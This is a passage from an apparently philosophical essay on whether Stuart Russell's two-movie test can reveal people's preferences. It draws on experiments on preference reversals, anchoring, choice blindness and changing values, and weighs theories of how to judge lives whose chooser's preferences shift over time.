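In many of the story pairs, one life has a higher income and the other is longer. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) gave an extreme version of this choice to about 20,000 people in seven countries, including Nigeria and the United States. Each person imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. They could keep their present standard of living until then, or buy a drug that would extend their life but leave them in poverty for the rest of it.

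Let θ be the share of a year's value that a person loses by being poor. If an ordinary year is worth 1, a year in poverty is worth 1 − θ. Suppose someone has D years left without the drug and would gain N more with it. If they value every year equally whenever it comes, they should take the drug when

(D + N)(1 − θ) > D, or equivalently θ < N/(D + N).

Someone who accepts twenty years in poverty instead of ten ordinary years therefore has a θ below 0.5. The researchers varied D and N to estimate how θ differs across people. The average was 0.71 and the median 0.95. They concluded that plausible values lie between 0.5 and 1, which means people would spend at most about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life.

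In the second round of the survey, the best offer anyone received was 44 years in poverty instead of 4 years at their present standard of living. In the United States, poverty meant living on less than about $16,800 per person a year. A person would take this offer if their θ were below 40/44, or about 0.91. The median θ was higher than that, so fewer than half of the people in that round whose answers the researchers analysed would have taken it.

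Most people would probably not keep this preference after watching both lives, because they would likely see many good days in the 44 years on a low income. In Nigeria, where the poverty line was $950 a year, the median was much lower, at 0.64. Nigerians may find living on very little less frightening because they know more about it. A simpler explanation is that many already live close to the poverty line and would have less to lose.

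Decerf and colleagues showed some people photographs of homes in their own country, including the home of a household below the poverty line, to make poverty easier to imagine. The photographs made almost no difference to the answers, which suggests that people hadn't simply misunderstood the question. But a photograph of a home conveys very little of what it's like to live there for decades.

The description of the cost seems to have mattered more. In another version of the question, the drug cost half the household's income. Among people who said this would make them poor, the median was only 0.56. The researchers expected a lower figure, because these people start out closer to poverty than most and may hope to draw on savings or work more. But when the question mentioned poverty, the median was nearly the same across social and economic groups. So the word "poverty" itself probably made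 some people less willing to choose the longer life.

The researchers also asked people whether others in their country would choose to live in poverty and die at 75, or live free from poverty and die at 50. Two thirds expected others to choose the shorter life. If people simply added up the value of the years, that choice would mean that a year in poverty was worth less than two thirds of a year free from poverty. But these answers are guesses about what other people want, and each life is described in a single sentence. Neither sentence mentions a family, though someone who dies at 50 may leave children who are still at school, and someone who lives to 75 may get to know her grandchildren.

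## Whether the choice reports a preference or creates one

When people reread the same two life stories after four weeks, about a quarter changed their choice. They may have misreported a preference, or they may have had none until someone asked. The two-movie test raises the same doubt. Suppose Ruth, 29, is a nurse in a city hospital. In one of her movies she stays there and ends up running a ward. In the other she takes over a small clinic on a remote island, where she delivers babies, sets broken bones and waits out storms. She has never thought about living on an island. If she picks the island after watching both movies, she may have discovered a preference she already had or formed one while watching.

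Russell claims that a preference with no effect on "any actual or hypothetical choice" would probably be meaningless. He also claims, on page 237 of *Human Compatible*, that there is an answer to which movie someone would prefer, "based on who you are now", just as there is an answer to whether they will like durian when they try it.

The claim about durian doesn't follow from the claim about meaning. Even if every real preference would affect some choice, some choices may not express a preference that the person already had. People will pick a number between one and ten if asked, but few of them preferred that number beforehand. So the analogy with durian has to support the definition on its own.

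### Liking a fruit and liking a life

The analogy works well for fruit. In Russell's example, Harriet is sure she won't like durian until someone slips a little into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. She was wrong about her own taste, which suggests that she had it before she discovered it. A machine might even detect a person's taste before the person does, for instance by finding a strong genetic predisposition to hate the flavour.

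Ruth's case is different because watching a movie of a whole life, unlike taking a bite of fruit, can change the viewer, as the convent movie could change Clara. By the end, Ruth may love the island because of attitudes she picked up while watching, such as pride in coping alone.

Ruth's character and the way someone shows her the movies could still together settle which life she would choose, even if she has no preference between the two today. Similarly, the current state of a lump of clay and the potter who works it may together determine that the finished pot will have a handle, although the clay doesn't have one yet.

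Russell allows for something between discovering a preference and acquiring one. He distinguishes preference update, in which a person learns more about the preferences she has, from preference change, in which her preferences become different. But he adds that an update can "add definiteness" to preferences that were weak and provisional. Suppose Ruth has a faint liking for quiet places, and the movie turns it into a firm preference for the island. She has learned something about herself, but her preference is also firmer than it was. If a different movie of the same two lives would have strengthened her faint liking for busy wards instead, then the movie she saw helped shape her preference as well as inform her.

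### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Many psychologists think that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than consulting a complete list. On this view, people put together an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can lead to a different answer.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found evidence of this with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. These two bets are worth almost the same on average. In one experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, without gambling. After about an hour of other work,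 they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price they would sell each one for.

Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Across six pairs of bets, the answers divided as follows:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
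| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Random mistakes can't explain this. Suppose that in a share p of cases the student truly prefers the safe bet, and that students sometimes slip when choosing and sometimes when setting prices. Call the four shares a and b in the top row, and c and d in the bottom row. The rates of slipping then cancel out, which leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

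For this table the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the odds matter more to them.

The researchers then tried the experiment on 14 students with real money, long explanations and three rounds of each question. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times. He also priced the safe bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He consistently ranked the safe bet higher when choosing and lower when pricing. A viewer could likewise choose the same movie at every screening without having a single preference that also fits her answers to other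 kinds of question.

In interviews after the experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out the conflict between answers to 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after seeing how a money pump could exploit them. Two refused, insisting that all their answers reflected how they truly felt. The nine who changed an answer may have corrected a mistake, or may have settled on a preference to satisfy an interviewer who pressed them harder the longer they resisted.

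Experienced gamblers also choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the experiment at a Las Vegas casino with 44 players, seven of them dealers. The players used their own money. They chose the safe bet from a pair of favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of these cases (81 percent) they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 10 percent of the time.

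A student in the 1971 experiment said that his view of a bet changed when he priced it because it "wasn't being compared with something". Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel tested a similar idea in *Attention and salience in preference reversals* (2022) by showing a second bet on the screen while people set a price. The reversal rate was 70 percent with the second bet in view and 67 percent without it in an online experiment with 256 people, and 63 and 60 percent in a laboratory experiment with 64 people. Eye tracking in the laboratory confirmed that people looked at the second bet, though only about twice on average. So people reverse because they are setting a price, whether or not they can see an alternative.

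Russell could reply that his test requires only a choice, so prices don't matter. That works if he needs only a ranking. But to measure how much better one life is than another with the lottery method, people have to match a life to a gamble, which is more like setting a price. Ruth might choose the island over the ward when she compares the movies but give the ward the higher number when she matches each life to a gamble separately, and neither answer would be obviously mistaken.

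### Arbitrary prices and a poetry reading

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that answers can look orderly even when they start from something arbitrary. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

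Ariely and colleagues suggest that the students began with only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine. Her number ends in 25, and she happens to agree to pay $25. She will then offer more than $25 for the better wine, since anything else would look silly. Her later answers are consistent with her first because she remembers it.

The desire to be consistent makes consistency weaker evidence for existing preferences. Someone who remembers all her choices and wants to be consistent will never choose in a circle, even if her first choice was a whim. Hammitt and Tunçel found few circular answers about ways to lengthen life, but some of their respondents may have been making later answers fit earlier ones. A viewer who ranks twenty lives could do the same.

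Arbitrary prices don't directly undermine the two-movie test, because people only have to say which life is better, and the students knew which wine they wanted more. A more serious problem is that people may not know whether they want something at all. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) is named after the scene in which Tom persuades his friends to pay him to let them whitewash a fence. In the experiment, a professor read Walt Whitman to a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about a minute and announced a 15-minute reading to be held a few days later. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit said whether they would attend if he paid them that many dollars. The others said whether they would pay that many dollars to attend. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that the digit determined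 which one they answered.

Everyone then said whether they would attend for free. Only 4 of the 46 students who had considered being paid said yes (9 percent), compared with 17 of the 35 who had considered paying (49 percent). The samples are small, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but it is too big to be due to chance.

The students resemble someone who has tasted durian and still can't say whether it is nice. They had already heard the professor read, and they could learn nothing more about him from the first question they answered. Some of them apparently had no settled view of the reading until that question led them to see it as a treat or a chore.

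Later research suggests that arbitrary numbers have less influence than the early experiments implied. Ariely and colleagues had also played an unpleasant noise to 132 people, mostly students, and asked how much money they would need to hear it again. People who first considered a payment of 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, and those who first considered 10 cents demanded about 40. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated this experiment, they found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, and concluded that the original had failed to replicate. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

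*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of anchoring effects on prices. It found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported, and using real money made no clear difference. *50 Years of Anchoring*, which covers judgements of all kinds, found a large average effect of 0.82 standard deviations. But its published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports that the influence may shrink or vanish when the number is random. An arbitrary question could therefore tip a close choice between the island and the ward, but these findings give no reason to think it could make Ruth want a life she finds dreadful.

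### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also misremember what they chose and then justify the option they rejected. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26 percent of the swaps. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the wrong photograph had, and one man said he liked earrings although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

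In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the durian test. Shoppers in a supermarket tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and sampled it again after the researchers had secretly switched the contents. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Someone who misses a switch may still have had a preference. The shoppers may have liked one jam slightly more and then trusted the label on the jar. In 2014, however, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people who had been given the face they rejected became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. They seem to have come to prefer that face because they believed they had preferred it the first time.

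Ruth would certainly notice if she chose the island and ended up on the ward. But she might be no better than the shoppers at explaining her choice. If she says she picked the island because she has always loved the sea, she may have come up with that reason after choosing, so her explanation is weak evidence that she had the preference before the screening.

### How much clear differences help

A defender of Russell can reply that these experiments use bets of equal value, strangers' faces and a professor reading poetry, so people had little reason to care which option they got. Choices should be much more stable when the options differ a great deal and people understand them well.

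Some of the evidence supports this. Nearly all the business students valued the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security numbers. According to a replication study quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, the economist Fabio Tufano tried and failed to influence how much money people wanted for drinking a bad-tasting liquid. Decision times also suggest that reversals happen when a choice is difficult. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people took longer over choices that they later contradicted with the prices they gave.

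But people may not be able to tell when their choices are insecure. The students in the 1971 experiment rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, and their ratings were just as high when they later reversed that preference. So Ruth's feeling that she strongly prefers the island wouldn't show that her preference is stable.

Important choices are not always clear. Ariely and colleagues accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad, but they suggest that decisions about marriage, work or emigration may be even easier to influence than decisions about their poetry reading, because they involve a mixture of very different experiences. Their example is a holiday with good food, quiet hours on the beach, screaming children and worries about money. Someone who remembers all of it may still not know whether it was good.

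Ruth can learn from the movies exactly how many storms there would be and how lonely she would feel in February, but not how much weight to give the loneliness against the babies she would deliver. Life in one of Russell's human battery farms needs no such weighing, because nearly everything in it counts against it. The reply is therefore convincing when one life is much better than the other, but not when the two are very different and neither is much better.

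Researchers also need to check which changes in presentation matter. The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that people look for good points when they choose an option and for bad points when they reject one. They could therefore pick an option with striking features of both kinds in either case. Ruth might pick the island both when asked which life she wants and when asked which she wants to rule out. But a replication with 1,026 people found this pattern in only two of Shafir's eight problems. Shafir and Cheek (2024) point out in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* that the replication used the original descriptions, and that what people find attractive may have changed since. For now, Shafir's finding is a weaker reason to doubt Ruth's verdict than the reversals between choices and prices.

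### Three views of what a preference is

Suppose Ruth chooses between the island and the ward, and picks whichever movie she sees second. Whether she has a preference depends partly on what preferences are.

Preferences might be dispositions to choose. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, Ruth could prefer the island before any screening, because she would choose it if she saw both movies. This fits Russell's definition well, since the definition requires only a hypothetical choice. But Ruth's choice depends on the order of the movies, so she has a separate disposition for each order and no disposition to choose the island in both. Someone who holds this view must either give a reason for favouring one order or accept that Ruth has no preference between the lives themselves.

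Mentalists such as Dietrich and List hold that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a demanding version of this view in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), where a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant to the comparison. On this view, one of Ruth's verdicts could be wrong. She may have judged the island better overall but picked the ward because it was fresh in her mind.

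But mentalism also makes it easier to say that the movies created her preference. Before the screening, Ruth had never compared the ward with the island, so she had only the likes and dislikes from which she would later make a total evaluation of the two. The dispositional view lets her have a preference she has never thought about, whereas Hausman's view seems to require some thinking first.

A third possibility is that preferences are only a useful summary of what people do and say. The average family may have 1.8 children, which is useful for planning schools, although no family has 1.8 children. Saying that Ruth prefers quiet places could similarly help predict many of her choices. On this view, if changing the order of the movies reverses her verdict, "Ruth prefers the island" is a poor summary, and there is no further fact about which life she really prefers.

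In practice, these views differ on what a machine should look for. On the mentalist view, it could be worth searching for the cause of Ruth's conflicting verdicts, because one of them may be a mistake. If preferences are only summaries, the machine should only record how her choice depends on the presentation. Much the same is true on the dispositional view, except that some dispositions might count for more than others.

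### Asking only short questions

If long movies can create preferences, one could ask shorter questions instead, as Stuart Armstrong proposed with what he calls one-step hypotheticals. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he locates preferences in the small mental models that people use to think about situations. Someone going to the cinema might imagine the evening with and without a friend, and feel that it would be better with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because the model leaves out almost everything else in the world.

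People use very few of these models at any moment. A translator may be unable to list everything she knows about a word, but she recalls it when she sees the word in a sentence. A one-step hypothetical is a brief prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, that would bring a model to mind and lead the person to make a judgement. It must be the first such prompt within a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier prompts haven't influenced the reaction. An AI would estimate how the person would react to each prompt, without actually presenting them all.

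Armstrong also wants to include questions people have never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. One objection is that such a question may force a person to make up an answer, which they then defend for the sake of consistency. Armstrong accepts that his questions would partly reveal preferences and partly create them. He expects different wordings to produce contradictory but not random answers, and he treats the pattern of contradictions as information about the person.

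For Ruth, the questions might be whether she would enjoy being the only nurse for miles, or how much she would miss her friends. Answering them would hardly change her, but it brings back the difficulty the movies were meant to remove. She doesn't know what that job is like, so she would be guessing, like Harriet before she tried durian. Someone would also have to combine hundreds of small answers into a verdict on two whole lives, and Ruth may have no view about how to do that.

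Armstrong thinks a lack of preferences about unfamiliar situations is harder to deal with than contradictions. By his standard, Ruth has no preference about the island until someone asks her, however gently.

A deeper objection is that a preference may be just a pattern in what someone does, rather than something to be found in the mind. Armstrong has a partial answer, because people do seem to imagine outcomes and feel that some are better than others. Anyone who has pictured an evening out and wished a friend could come has had something like a partial preference. But it doesn't follow that Ruth's mind also contains a preference between two sixty-year lives.

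### When a verdict is determinate

All three views can use a test that doesn't depend on finding a preference in Ruth's head. Under one rule suggested for Clara, she prefers a life only if she would choose it after every reasonable showing. The test makes that idea a matter of degree. Suppose many copies of Ruth as she is today each watch the same two lives, but with a different order, narrator or final question. Her verdict is determinate to the degree that the copies agree.

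If s is the share of copies who choose the island, one simple measure is

D = |2s − 1|.

D is 1 if all the copies agree and 0 if they split evenly. If 19 copies out of 20 choose the island, D is 0.9, and it makes sense to say that Ruth prefers the island. If only 11 do, D is 0.1, and any one copy's verdict depends mostly on how she saw the movies or on chance. Asking each copy to judge several times, with her memory of the earlier answers removed, would help separate the effect of how she saw the movies from random slips.

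Much depends on which ways of showing the lives are reasonable. A showing is unreasonable if it lies to Ruth, exhausts her, pressures her to answer, or includes the island's storms but leaves out the ward's night shifts. A showing must not be excluded because of the verdict it leads to, since anyone could then make Ruth's preference come out however they liked. People will still disagree about some cases, such as how long to dwell on a patient's death. These disagreements matter little when D is 0.9 but could easily change the majority when D is 0.1.

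Harriet's taste for durian would probably do well on this test, because she would enjoy it on a plate as well as in a fruit salad. Ruth's choice could do equally well even if she formed her attitude to the island while watching. If she made the same choice after every reasonable showing, it would depend on what all the showings had in common, which is the two lives and who Ruth is now. Russell's claim on page 237 requires only that, and not that the preference was in her mind beforehand.

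A high score doesn't mean that Ruth today would recognise the verdict as her own. Every copy might choose the life of a lotus eater, including copies who would have been horrified by it an hour before the movie began.

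## When preferences change during the life being chosen

Jonas is 26 and reports for a national newspaper. In one movie (life A), he becomes a foreign correspondent and spends thirty years covering wars and elections. In the other (life B), he takes over as editor of the weekly paper in his home town. After watching both, he prefers A, regardless of the order of the movies or who narrates them. But the movies also show his preferences changing. In life A, he gradually stops caring about being where the news happens and envies colleagues who eat dinner with their children. In life B, he comes to love a job that he finds rather small at 26.

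If people make the same choice between two life stories again after four weeks, their preference is stable in the short run. It is stable in the long run if they would still rank the two lives the same way ten or thirty years later. Some tastes drift with age, whatever a person does. Others change because of the life the person leads, which is a bigger problem for the two-movie test because how Jonas will eventually rank the two lives depends on which one he chooses.

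### Learning what one wants and coming to want something else

Russell counts Harriet's discovery that she likes durian as a preference update, not a preference change. *Human Compatible* (page 242) places drugs and brain surgery at the opposite extreme. They can give a person new preferences without providing any evidence about the old ones.

One difference between the two is that nobody can predict the direction of their own updates. Suppose Harriet thinks she is equally likely to rate durian 10 or 0. Her best estimate today is 5. Tasting it will move her rating up or down by 5 points, but she can't say which. If she expected her rating to fall, she should already have lowered it. So for an update,

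rating now = expected rating later.

A preference change doesn't have to satisfy this equation. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer for the rocks, but knowing this gave him no reason to want to do so beforehand.

Any updates therefore happen while the viewer watches the movies, before he chooses. If Jonas hadn't seen them, his enthusiasm for life A might fade as he learned how lonely hotels are. If he has watched a complete movie of that life, he already knows this, so if his rating of it still falls while he is living it, his preferences must have changed.

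Russell thinks changes in preference raise two problems. It isn't clear whether to judge a life by the person's earlier or later preferences, and there seems to be no rational basis for seeking a change. If Harriet prefers A to B, why would she undergo an experience that will make her prefer B, and then choose B?

Ulysses dealt with the first problem by having his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said during the song. Few people would side with the bewitched Ulysses. The spell is short and deadly, and if he survives he will agree with his earlier self.

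Russell's other example, medical treatment near the end of life, is harder. He writes that people's preferences about it often change dramatically once they become seriously ill. Suppose a woman of 50 signs a document refusing a ventilator, and at 70, with failing lungs and a clear mind, asks for one. Her new preference isn't caused by a spell that will wear off. Doctors would normally follow her current wishes, and it would seem cruel to hold her to what she wanted when she was healthy. So neither "respect the earlier preference" nor "respect the later one" works as a general rule.

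### How much people expect to change

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) tested whether people foresee such changes. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 described their own personalities in a short questionnaire. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 28-year-olds expected to change by 38 with how much 38-year-olds thought they had changed since 28.

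People predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The same was true of basic values, such as security and success, in a study of 2,717 people, and of favourite music, food, holidays, hobbies and best friends in a study of another 7,130. The gap in values and preferences was smaller among older people but remained even in the oldest group.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the research relied on people's memories of themselves instead of measuring how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues did make one comparison with measured change, using 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The Americans' two tests correlated at 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, current personality correlated at 0.51 with remembered personality and at 0.65 with predicted personality. A higher correlation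 means less change, so people seem to have remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little.

This is a reasonable answer to Jarrett about personality, though the two groups took different tests, and the researchers recruited their own sample through the website of a French television show about happiness. The researchers had no comparable check for values or preferences, which matter more for Jonas. Instead, they argue that people are unlikely to forget who their best friend was ten years ago.

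The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, reported by the science writer Berreby. He argued that someone can expect to change a great deal without expecting any particular change. Suppose each of five preferences has an independent 30 percent chance of changing within ten years. The best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so a person who answers "the same" five times is reasoning correctly, even though there is an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one will change.

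The study's supplement gives this objection some support. People had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to "same" or "different". On the full scale, the standardised effect was 0.06 instead of 0.19. But the effect remained, and another 1,163 people showed the same pattern when asked how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but for preferences the error may be smaller than the main results suggest.

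The researchers also found a possible cost. In a survey of 170 people, those who imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years' time would pay $129 on average. Those who imagined seeing their favourite band of ten years ago within the next week would pay $80. (Some of the difference may have come from a belief that the older bands were past their best.)

Jonas could make the same mistake about his career. If a colleague warned him that he would eventually want a settled life, he might reply that he isn't that sort of person. Watching a movie of his life would correct his forecast, but he would still have to decide how much his older self's wishes should count.

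### How illness changes what people will accept

Patients provide some of the best evidence that living a life changes how people value it. In 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy if it gave them three more months of life. Ten percent of healthy people said yes, compared with 42 percent of cancer patients. David Sackett and George Torrance found a similar gap for kidney dialysis in 1978. On a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, the public rated life on dialysis at 0.39 and patients at 0.56.

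Changed preferences may explain only part of these gaps. Healthy people may picture the hospital visits and forget that a patient still reads, gossips and watches football, a mistake that a movie would correct. Patients may also use the scale differently, if they compare themselves with other patients instead of with healthy people. Only a gap that remains after allowing for both would show that illness had changed what people care about.

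A 2006 study by Dylan Smith and colleagues comes closer to the two-movie test. They surveyed people who had once had a colostomy, which makes the bowel empty into a bag outside the body, and had later had it reversed. These people had lived both ways. They rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. This suggests that ignorance alone does not explain why the public rates it lower than current patients do.

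Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or they may have regained a healthy person's priorities along with their health. The movies could prevent the forgetting but not the change of priorities, because a viewer has to judge the lives from some point of view, and Jonas at 26 doesn't share the older editor's.

### Whose rating should decide

Suppose that after watching both movies, Jonas rates life A 10 and life B 6. Twenty years into A, he would rate it 5. Twenty years into B, he would rate that life 9.

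| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas today | 10 | 6 |
| Jonas after twenty years of A | 5 | – |
| Jonas after twenty years of B | – | 9 |

If only his present ratings count, he should choose A, because he now rates A 10 and B 6. If what counts is how he would later rate each life while living it, he should choose B, because he would rate B 9 and A 5. If his present and later ratings count equally, the two lives tie with an average of 7.5.

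The last two methods assume that ratings by different selves are on the same scale. When Jonas at 26 gives one life 10 and another 6, he clearly prefers the first. But when a weary correspondent gives a 5 and a cheerful editor gives a 9, the editor may just rate more generously. Taking one point off the editor's rating would bring B's average down to 7 and break the tie in favour of A. If the ratings showed only how each man ranks the lives, comparing the correspondent's 5 with the editor's 9 would be meaningless. Only the rule that uses Jonas's present ratings avoids this problem.

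#### Parfit and the present self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit treats the present as special because he thinks what a person has reason to do can depend on what they care about now. His example is someone who longed for years to be a poet and no longer wants to. He had wanted to write poems even if he later stopped wanting to, but most people would agree that this old desire gives him no reason to write them today. If a desire gives no reason to act once it is gone, one can ask why a desire the person doesn't have yet should give one.

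Parfit also argues that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. He imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he commits himself to the plan in a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her. In middle age he begs her. She may feel that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that the man in front of her can't release her from it.

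On this approach, Jonas may choose A. The main objection is that the older correspondent has to live for decades with a choice he had no say in. Parfit answers that badly harming one's later self can be morally wrong, much as harming another person is. But this protects the correspondent only from serious harm, and a life he rates 5 may not count as serious harm.

Caring less about weakly connected selves can also have an odd effect. Suppose the editor's rating counts as much as Jonas's present one, but the correspondent's counts only half as much because war has changed him more. Life A then averages (10 + ½ × 5)/1½, or about 8.3, which is higher than B's 7.5. The correspondent's unhappiness counts for less because the life that caused it also changed him so much. Parfit didn't propose this calculation, but anyone who turns degrees of connection into weights has to deal with this effect.

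#### Bykvist and the self who lives the life

Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) identifies a difficulty: whether someone acted prudently should be judged by their own idea of what is good, but that idea keeps changing. Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers someone who will want to be single if he marries and married if he stays single. Asking which life he will prefer doesn't help, because he will regret either choice.

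In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist proposes comparing how much the person would like each life while living it. Suppose that if the man marries, he will rate marriage −2 and single life 0, because he will expect perfection from a marriage. If he stays single, he will rate marriage 8 and single life 6. Bykvist compares the husband's −2 for marriage with the bachelor's 6 for single life and concludes that staying single is better for him. The bachelor's 8 for marriage doesn't count, because he wouldn't rate marriage that highly if he were married.

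For Jonas, this means comparing 5 with 9 and choosing B. Bykvist's model assumes that people keep the same attitude throughout a life, so applying it to Jonas means ignoring the years before he warms to the weekly paper. Bykvist responds to the worry about scales by saying that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. That seems fair for large differences, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a 7 from an 8.

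His rule can also favour a life that every version of a person ranks lower. Suppose the correspondent rated A at 0 and B at −2, while the editor rated A at 8 and B at 6. Both men prefer A, but Bykvist would say that B is better for Jonas, because the editor likes his own life (6) and the correspondent feels nothing much about his (0). Even if this is right about Jonas's welfare, B isn't his preference, since neither he nor either of the men he might become prefers it.

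The main objection to Bykvist's rule concerns ideals. As he points out, an ideal doesn't usually depend on the person continuing to hold it. Someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer minds. But if he would rate his life 9 as a contented swindler and 7 as an honest clerk, Bykvist's rule favours the swindler's life. Bykvist restricts his theory to preferences that are already rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude the swindler's, but then his answer to the objection depends largely on that restriction.

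#### Pettigrew and the average

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) after a long struggle to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes that people facing such choices treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves, and choose by a weighted average of what those selves value.

Leaving out past selves, let w be the weight on Jonas's present ratings and 1 − w the weight on the later ones. The two lives then score

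A = 10w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 5w

B = 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w

These are equal when w is ½. A wins when w is higher and B when it is lower. If Jonas would keep his present values for ten of the next forty years and hold the later ones for thirty, weighting by time would make w equal to ¼, and B would win by 8.25 to 6.25. But how long a person holds a view is not obviously the right measure of how much it should count, and Jonas at 26 might reasonably ask why the values of later selves who may never exist should override his own.

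Averaging also relies on a common scale more than Bykvist's rule does, because every point affects the total. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that the utilities in ordinary decision theory don't provide a common scale. Each self's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they were for Leila and her classmate, so averaging the selves' utilities requires a further fact about how their scales match up. Isaacs would have people decide by their present utilities, which avoids the problem but counts the older Jonas's preferences only if the younger one cares about him.

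Russell's definition also uses the present self's preferences, so Jonas prefers A. That needn't make Jonas callous, because a viewer who has watched the correspondent's later years can take the correspondent's unhappiness into account. Perhaps Jonas would have rated A even higher without that unhappiness. If so, including the correspondent's rating of 5 in an average would count the same unhappiness twice.

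### Which changes to trust

How much the editor's 9 should count depends partly on how he came to give it. He may have discovered how satisfying it is to write for people he meets in the street. Or he may have applied for foreign postings for years without getting one, and then told himself that foreign correspondents are show-offs.

The political theorist Jon Elster studied changes of the latter kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is available without the person intending it. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and with learning from experience. One sign of sour grapes is that the preference reverses when the option becomes available again. If a newspaper offered the editor a posting in Nairobi and he accepted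 immediately, his contempt for correspondents was probably never sincere.

By this test, the former colostomy patients seem to have adapted while they were ill, since their view of the condition worsened again after they recovered. But forgetting would produce the same pattern. Jonas may not be able to apply the test to life B, because perhaps no one in that movie ever offers the editor a way out.

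Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), discusses people who adapt to injustice. One woman she describes, Jayamma, carried bricks in southern India for lower pay than the men and saw no point in protesting. Nussbaum concludes that contentment can't settle whether a life is acceptable. She proposes a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, even if they have learned to live without them, such as living in good health and taking part in politics.

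A machine that took this advice would need a theory of what people are entitled to, as well as information about their preferences, and Russell wanted to avoid building a single theory of the good life into machines. The advice could also lead to dismissing people who speak from experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to treating disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. If a doctor discounted the dialysis patients' 0.56 as adaptation, the only opinions left would come from people who had never been on dialysis.

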